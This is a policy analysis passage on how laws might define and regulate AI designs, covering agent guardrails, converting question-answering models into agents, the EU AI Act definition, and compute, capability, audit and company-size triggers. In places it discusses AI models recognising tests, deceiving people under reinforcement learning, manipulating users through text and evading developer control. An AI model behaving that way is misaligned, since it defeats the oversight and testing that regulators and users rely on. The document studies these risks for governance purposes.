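A guardrail's effectiveness could change when the agent changes. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI system it guards, so a developer that upgraded only the agent might lose the guardrail's legal benefit. An agent can also keep making proposals after one is blocked. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100.

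Scientist AI can also become the agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have a program carry out the answers, much as the clinic's program does. They also suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails, would be a good starting point for building a safer agent. A law that reduced the duties for any product containing a Scientist AI would cover an agent with a guardrail, an agent without one and a service that only answers questions.

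### When a checker verifies an agent's work

The verified xv6 kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich produced with Claude Code is also a mixed case. The finished kernel is verified regardless of who or what wrote the proofs, but Claude Code is an agent that can edit files and run programs while it works. The proof checker doesn't examine those actions, so an agent could write a correct proof and also delete somebody's files.

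A law could deal with this by giving credit for the proof only to the software it covers. A hospital that installed the kernel would get the benefit, while a company that ran the agent would have the duties that apply to agents.

Deciding what credit to give is harder when the check happens during use, as with AWS's checks on chatbot answers. AWS's software reports whether an answer contradicts the customer's rules, but the customer's application can show the answer anyway, in which case the verifier protects nobody. A reasonable legal test would be whether an output that fails the check can still reach the user or take effect. An inspector could find out by feeding the system answers that should fail.

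### Why the EU dropped its list of techniques

The EU's experience shows some of the difficulties of defining AI by technique. Its 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), which collects comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces this wording. The list included machine learning and logic-based techniques, which Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes, as well as statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. It was broad enough to cover fairly ordinary statistics, though a European Parliament summary of the proposal called the definition "future-proof".

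The adopted AI Act replaced the list with a description of what AI systems do. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this description into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after release, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

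Adaptation is optional, and the autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A system only has to be able to generate an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified. Chatbots and agents therefore both count as AI systems, and Scientist AI would too.

The techniques didn't disappear completely. A recital, which is a passage explaining the law, still describes inference in terms of machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission also had to explain which software falls outside the definition. The guidelines exclude four groups:

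- Systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, such as machine learning that makes a physics simulation run faster. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here.
- Basic data processing, such as a database search, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of past sales.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.
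- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

These exclusions are hard to apply consistently. The Commission suggests that long-established use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing, but length of use has more to do with a method's age than with its risks. It excludes the chess program but lists search methods among the techniques that count as AI. It says the autonomy element doesn't refer to any particular technique or model architecture, yet concludes that classification should depend on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, responded to the first published version with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update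 them as new questions and uses arise.

Exclusions like these could accidentally favor older designs. A bank might score loan applicants with logistic regression instead of a neural network if it thought the regression model would fall outside the Act, even if both methods made equally harmful mistakes. The exclusion may not cover this use, since the Commission discusses regression only in connection with optimization. The status of verifiable systems is also unclear. The Commission counts deductive engines as AI, so a program that searches for proofs probably qualifies, but a checker that only follows fixed rules might not.

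The new definition wasn't enough for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal mostly assigned duties by a system's intended use and these models have no single intended use. The adopted Act therefore regulates them in a new chapter, which contains the compute threshold discussed earlier.

One passage in the guidelines does describe a conversion. If a recruitment system suggests candidates and people evaluate them, its outputs are recommendations, but if software applies the suggestions automatically, they become decisions. Both are outputs of an AI system, so this change doesn't affect whether the definition applies. The EU largely avoided having to separate designs by including nearly all of them in its definition and imposing duties on only a few. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

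### Four ways to define a regulated design

A law that does need to separate designs can define them by technique, component, behavior, or permissions and tools.

| Defined by | Example of a rule | Change that defeats it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Extra duties for models trained by reinforcement learning | Training a new model to imitate one trained that way | Somebody with the training code and records |
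| Component | Fewer duties for agents with an approved guardrail | Installing the guardrail but ignoring its warnings | An inspector who can run the whole system |
| Behavior | Extra duties for systems that complete long tasks alone | Adding a better scaffold after the test | An outside tester with a working copy |
| Permissions and tools | Extra duties for systems that can make payments or change records | Connecting a new tool after the inspection | The deployer, and the banks or database owners that receive its requests |

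A definition based on training technique misses the clinic's conversion, because nobody retrained the model. Developers can also get similar behavior from different training. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents even though its developer had trained it only to predict text. But technique may be the only way to define a Scientist AI. In a short conversation it might look like an ordinary chatbot, and regulators could confirm only from its training records that nobody had rewarded it for real-world outcomes.

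Defining designs by their components is attractive for verifiable designs, because a law can name the part that does the checking. But a developer can sell the parts separately, or combine parts that are harmless alone. Aguirre favors composite systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, but in which no single component approaches human-level general intelligence. He expects people to be able to monitor how the components work together, because the components would communicate in ways people can understand. If a rule had regulators examine each component separately, they couldn't tell such a system from an unmonitored one built from the same parts.

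A behavioral definition covers the converted system no matter how the clinic built it, and the tester doesn't need the developer's secrets. Its main weakness is that autonomy is hard to measure, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

If a rule classified systems by what they are permitted to do, the clinic's system would change class when the program gained the power to place orders. Outsiders can help enforce this kind of rule. For example, a bank could refuse any automated payment that doesn't carry a credential.

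But a system can have influence without having permissions. A model that can only send email might persuade an employee to make a payment. Gwern notes that Google Maps changes traffic across a city even though it only gives directions. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's idea, one participant suggests that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't choose its words to get a particular reaction. The participant admits that the more specific the definition gets, the less confident they are that most powerful AIs will be tools. A law would need a very specific definition, and the wording of advice is poor evidence of why the system chose that wording.

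Permissions seem the best of the four for conversion, because they change when answers start to have direct effects. They don't help much with a model that manipulates its users through text alone. For that, a regulator would need behavioral tests and perhaps the training records.

### Who should have the duties?

The information needed for these tests is usually spread across several companies. The model's developer has the training records. The company that builds the system knows how the model, scaffold and guardrail fit together. The deployer, the clinic in the example, decides which accounts the system can use. Each should probably have the duties it can carry out. The clinic can't say much about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the clinic has given the agent access to its payroll.

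If that were the whole rule, however, the developer of a convertible model could profit from agents while small customers had most of the duties. A law could also make the developer responsible for conversions it should expect, especially if it sells tools or publishes instructions for them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for signs of conversion in the requests it receives. Repeated requests that contain a goal, a list of actions and the result of the last action are a fairly clear sign of an agent. The developer could require customers to register such uses and cut off those that don't. But some customers would disguise their requests, and checking requests raises privacy concerns, particularly for a clinic.

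This doesn't work for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see later requests or withdraw access. Aguirre warns that users can probably remove any safety measures in such a model, and he wants strong restrictions on which ones developers may release. A regulator would have to class the model by what users could easily turn it into, as under Aguirre's tiers, so a non-agentic design would bring little legal benefit unless it was very hard to turn into an agent.

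Open weights also make some claims easier to check. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals without the company's approval, and a regulator can test the exact model that people use. Permission controls still work, because a bank can refuse an unauthorized payment no matter which model initiated it.

### Requiring readable reasoning

Lawmakers could also regulate one feature without classifying the whole design. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a law could require developers to keep this reasoning in language that people can read. The rule could apply equally to chatbots, agents and hybrids, but it would mostly burden designs that reason in internal numbers, or in which several models exchange messages that people can't interpret. Aguirre accepts that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in such ways, but he thinks human understanding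 should take priority. As with software that advises doctors, though, the written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with a system that would assign a probability to each statement in its explanation and use these probabilities to help determine the answer. They acknowledge that the model might still hold beliefs that it can't express in words. As with the medical software, an inspector could change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

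## Would rules based on capability, harm or company size work better?

Rules about autonomy, compute and proofs use a feature of a system's design as a stand-in for how dangerous the system is. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law relies on a stand-in that doesn't work. Legislators could instead base rules on what a system can do, what harm it causes, or which company built it.

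### Technology-neutral rules

A technology-neutral rule should last longer than one that names a design. Legislators would have to amend a law on "neural networks that give medical advice" if developers moved to another method, but not a law on "software that gives medical advice". A neutral rule also lets developers look for the cheapest way to comply, and they gain less by relabeling an agent as an assistant. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm argues that the EU's AI Act should stay relevant as AI changes because it sorts systems by risk instead of using a fixed list of technologies.

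The same broad wording makes these rules vague. A start-up can learn very little about what to build from a duty to "take reasonable care to prevent serious harm", and courts may need years to work out the details. Regulators often issue guidance to supply those details, and the guidance tends to refer to specific designs again, as happened when the European Commission tried to explain which software counts as AI.

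Neutral wording also works poorly when the danger comes from a particular technique. If Cohen and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning can give a capable agent a reason to deceive people, a law that doesn't mention training methods can't easily address that danger. Even careful drafters tend to assume the products they already know. For example, a seemingly neutral duty to test "each new version" is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning after release, because it has no clear versions.

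A rule that doesn't mention architecture can still favor some architectures over others. Suppose a law requires banks to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. A bank that scores applicants with a points table can read the reasons off the table, such as 40 points lost for missed payments and 15 for a short credit history. A bank that uses a neural network needs a tool to estimate which facts mattered, and has to check that the estimates are right. Suppose that, before the cost of explanations, the network is worth 68 a year to the bank and the table 60. If explanations cost 12 a year for the network and 1 for the table, these values fall to 56 and 59, and the bank switches to the table.

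Favoring models that are easier to explain may be justified. If the law is meant to give applicants reasons so they can correct mistakes, an opaque model makes that harder. But a rule's wording can disadvantage opaque models more than this purpose requires. For example, a rule requiring banks to disclose "the formula" could exclude a neural network even if its explanations were accurate.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

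Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a system can do something dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. This is a more direct measure of danger than compute or autonomy, and it would cover a small model that performed as well as a large one.

But if a capability triggers duties, developers might avoid them by not testing for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a trigger would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing what their models can do. The public currently relies on developers for much of this information. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a capability that triggers duties costing $20 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $7 million, while a developer that doesn't test pays nothing.

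The best reply is to require testing for any model that meets an easily checked first condition, such as a certain amount of training compute. In the example, the developer would test if the fine for skipping the test were more than $7 million and the regulator always noticed. If the regulator noticed only half the time, the fine would have to be more than $14 million. Regulators could also run tests themselves. Mondaq reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to model developers on 29 August 2026. If the information it receives is insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

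Timing is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts also disagree about how to measure them, and if Cohen and colleagues are right, nobody can safely test some agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think it might be reasonable to put duties on a developer whose system clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, as long as legislators draft the rule cautiously.

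Capability tests can also favor one architecture. If evaluators only ask a chat model questions, they will miss what it could do with tools, and its developer may avoid legal duties even though customers can easily turn the model into an agent. If evaluators test the model with the best tools available, a developer that sells only a chatbot may take on duties because of an agent it doesn't sell. Testing with tools seems better for models that customers can easily convert, but it removes much of the legal advantage of selling a chatbot.

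### Duties to prevent harm, checked by auditors

Rules that specify a result work well when inspectors can measure it often, as with pollution from a factory chimney. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. If a law capped a system's risk of causing a disaster at 0.1% per year, a system with fifty times that risk, or 5% per year, would still have a 77% chance of going five years without a disaster. To be 95% confident that a type of system met the limit, a regulator would need about 3,000 disaster-free years of operation, added up across many copies.

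Inspectors therefore have to measure something other than the result, and companies can aim at that measurement instead. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and kept pollution low only during them. AI models that recognize tests create a similar problem, even if nobody designed them to.

Auditors can examine a company's procedures instead. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315 or the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, was signed on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement starts in 2028. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model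 is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls.

The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company could promise a few weak tests, run them and pass. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, claims more broadly that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have all walked back or worked around their own commitments. The penalties in Illinois are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

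The best argument for these audits is that they make developers' promises public and harder to break. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can penalize false statements about whether it follows the framework. Legislators can then compare companies and perhaps turn the best practices into requirements. This is a sensible way to start while experts disagree about which practices are adequate, but it will probably catch companies that break their promises more often than companies that promise too little.

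The Illinois law could also slightly favor chatbots over agents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a listed type of incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Chatbots could plausibly cause one listed type, expert-level help with a weapon. The other types are cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. An agent's developer probably has more to assess under these other types, so the same duty is likely to add more to K for an agent than for a chatbot.

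California's approach is voluntary. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

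CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier draft in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This could have favored designs that certifiers know how to check, perhaps including verifiable ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a draft with a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", neither of which is in the final law. A company that wants to use an audit in court still has a reason to pick a design that auditors understand, but the reward is much less certain than it would have been with the presumption.

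Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. This should help with the conflict of interest in private audits, where the audited company pays the auditor. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client that could hire a different one next year.

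### Duties on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on computing power.

They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models at coding and math. California's vetoed SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it, because it was trained with too little compute. A rule based on company spending would cover OpenAI whatever the size of the model.

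Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no unusual knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker, by contrast, usually can't make a drug riskier once it has left the factory.

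This trigger gives companies much less reason to choose a design just to avoid the law. A company can't get its spending below $1 billion by renaming an agent or by moving computation from training to inference. It could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan say banking and labor law already have tests for treating connected companies as one. Illinois already adds together the revenue of affiliated companies. An attempt to evade the rule would also probably be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

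The main weakness of rules based on company size is that small companies may also build dangerous systems. A separate Illinois bill included a proposed finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The gap between small and large companies could close quickly. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of four each year, a rate within the range Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite for compute, a capability that costs $500 million to train today would cost less than $8 million in three years.

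Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their best reply is that the most advanced developers will still need special attention, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at their companies first. Watching those companies would give governments some warning, about three years in the example, in which they could protect critical infrastructure.

How the law measures size also matters. A research company that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger but not the one in Illinois, where audits apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois also requires the company to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the framework covers only models above that threshold. The state merely encourages developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. Davis Wright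 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so those laws probably share this gap.

### Four systems under four triggers

The table applies each kind of trigger to four invented systems. For compute, it uses the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶. The autonomy rule covers any system that takes many steps without a person's approval, and the company-size rule covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI.

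| System | Compute | Autonomy | Dangerous capability | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered in the EU, not in Illinois | Not covered | Unknown without test results | Unknown without the developer's accounts |
| The same model running for days with tools | Covered in the EU, not in Illinois | Covered, unless a person approves its actions | Unknown without tests that include the tools | Unknown without the developer's accounts |
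| Small model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the same tools | Not covered | Covered, unless a person approves its actions | Unknown without tests that include the tools | Unknown without the developer's accounts |
| Narrow protein-design model trained with 10²² FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown without specialist biological tests | Unknown without the developer's accounts |

The compute rules treat the chat model and the large agent alike but don't cover the small agent. The Illinois rules wouldn't cover any of the four systems, no matter who built them.

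The autonomy rule covers both agents. It doesn't cover the chat model, even if the model gives excellent instructions for making a weapon, or the protein-design model, even if some of its designs are toxic.

The capability rule could cover all four systems or none. It will miss any danger that evaluators don't think to test for. The protein-design model is the most likely to be missed, because it can't answer the written questions evaluators would ask a chatbot. Someone would have to test whether it can design harmful proteins, but a regulator might never look at such a small model.

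Whether the company-size rule covers a system depends entirely on who made it. If a large company built the chat model and the large agent, a start-up built the small agent and a university built the protein-design model, the rule would miss the small agent and the protein-design model. If the large company had also built the protein-design model, its spending on that model wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because the model is narrow. A regulator could still require the company to manage the model's risks along with the rest of its work.

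Legislators can also combine triggers. A law that applied to any system meeting either the EU's compute threshold or the autonomy rule would cover everything in the table except the protein-design model. Requiring two conditions, as the Illinois audit rule does, covers fewer systems because a system is exempt if it fails either one. Legislators could reasonably use compute, autonomy or company size to decide which systems need testing, then use the test results to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The protein-design model would still need a separate rule for biological tools.

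### Keeping a design-based rule current

A legislature might still prefer a rule that names a design, such as a license requirement for agents that can run for more than a day without approval. It would then need a way to keep the rule up to date.

One option is a rebuttable presumption, like the one the EU attaches to its compute threshold. The law would treat a long-running agent as dangerous unless its developer proved otherwise. An agent that only sorts telescope images could then get an exemption without an amendment to the law. But the presumption wouldn't cover a dangerous system that runs for just under a day, so the regulator would also need the power to designate systems, as the European Commission has. Proving safety also costs money, which favors companies with large legal departments.

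An expiry date forces legislators to look at the rule again. Dean Ball has separately proposed licensing private bodies to oversee AI developers. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, he considers the scheme temporary, to be replaced once people know more about the risks. With an expiry date, however, a busy or divided legislature might let a useful rule lapse. Legislators could reduce this risk by having a general duty of care take over when the specific rule expires.

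A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while officials reconsider it. In Illinois, a state agency must report every year from January 2029, two years after the law takes effect, and may recommend changes to the law. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be 16 to 25 times larger at the first report than when the law took effect. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and standards specifically. Either way, the legislature would still have to pass any amendment. California's SB 813 requires regular reviews of the criteria for auditors but doesn't set an interval.

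Legislators can also let a regulator amend the rule directly, which is faster. But Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that frequent updates would make a compute threshold work, since it would still measure only training compute. The regulator would therefore need power to change what the rule measures. That is a lot of power to give officials, especially as few have much technical expertise.

The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would have more expertise, but critics expect it either to serve the industry or to write stifling rules. Designing its governance carefully can limit both problems, according to Lawfare. Large companies that already sell agents might also write rules that favor their own architectures.

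### Can developers plan around a changing rule?

A rule that officials can easily change may discourage a design even if they never change it. Suppose a developer can build an agent worth 40 after all current costs, or a simpler system worth 30. If there is a probability p that regulators will add 30 to the agent's costs once it is on sale, the agent is worth 40 − 30p on average. The developer will choose the simpler system whenever p is above one-third.

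Decisions without published criteria are worse, because developers can hardly estimate p. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position might well prefer a strict rule it could read in advance.

Fixed rules can become outdated when AI methods change. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that improving AI by training ever larger models made it unusually easy to regulate, partly because officials could track the chips and electricity. If progress comes from other methods, developers will still be able to plan around a fixed compute threshold, but the threshold will be less useful to officials.

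Regulators should probably keep the procedure for setting thresholds fixed and let the numbers change. For example, a regulator could review a threshold every January, publish its reasons and give two years' notice of any change. In the earlier example, a change announced when the agent went on sale would then add costs only in the agent's third year. If the cost were spread evenly over the years, the change would add 10 instead of 30, and the agent would remain the better choice unless the change was certain.

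Long notice also lets a dangerous system stay in use after officials learn about the danger. The regulator would therefore need an emergency power to act at once, but only against dangers that the law describes in advance. Its emergency orders could expire after 90 days unless a court extended them, so a developer could lose a few months of sales but wouldn't face a permanent new rule without warning.
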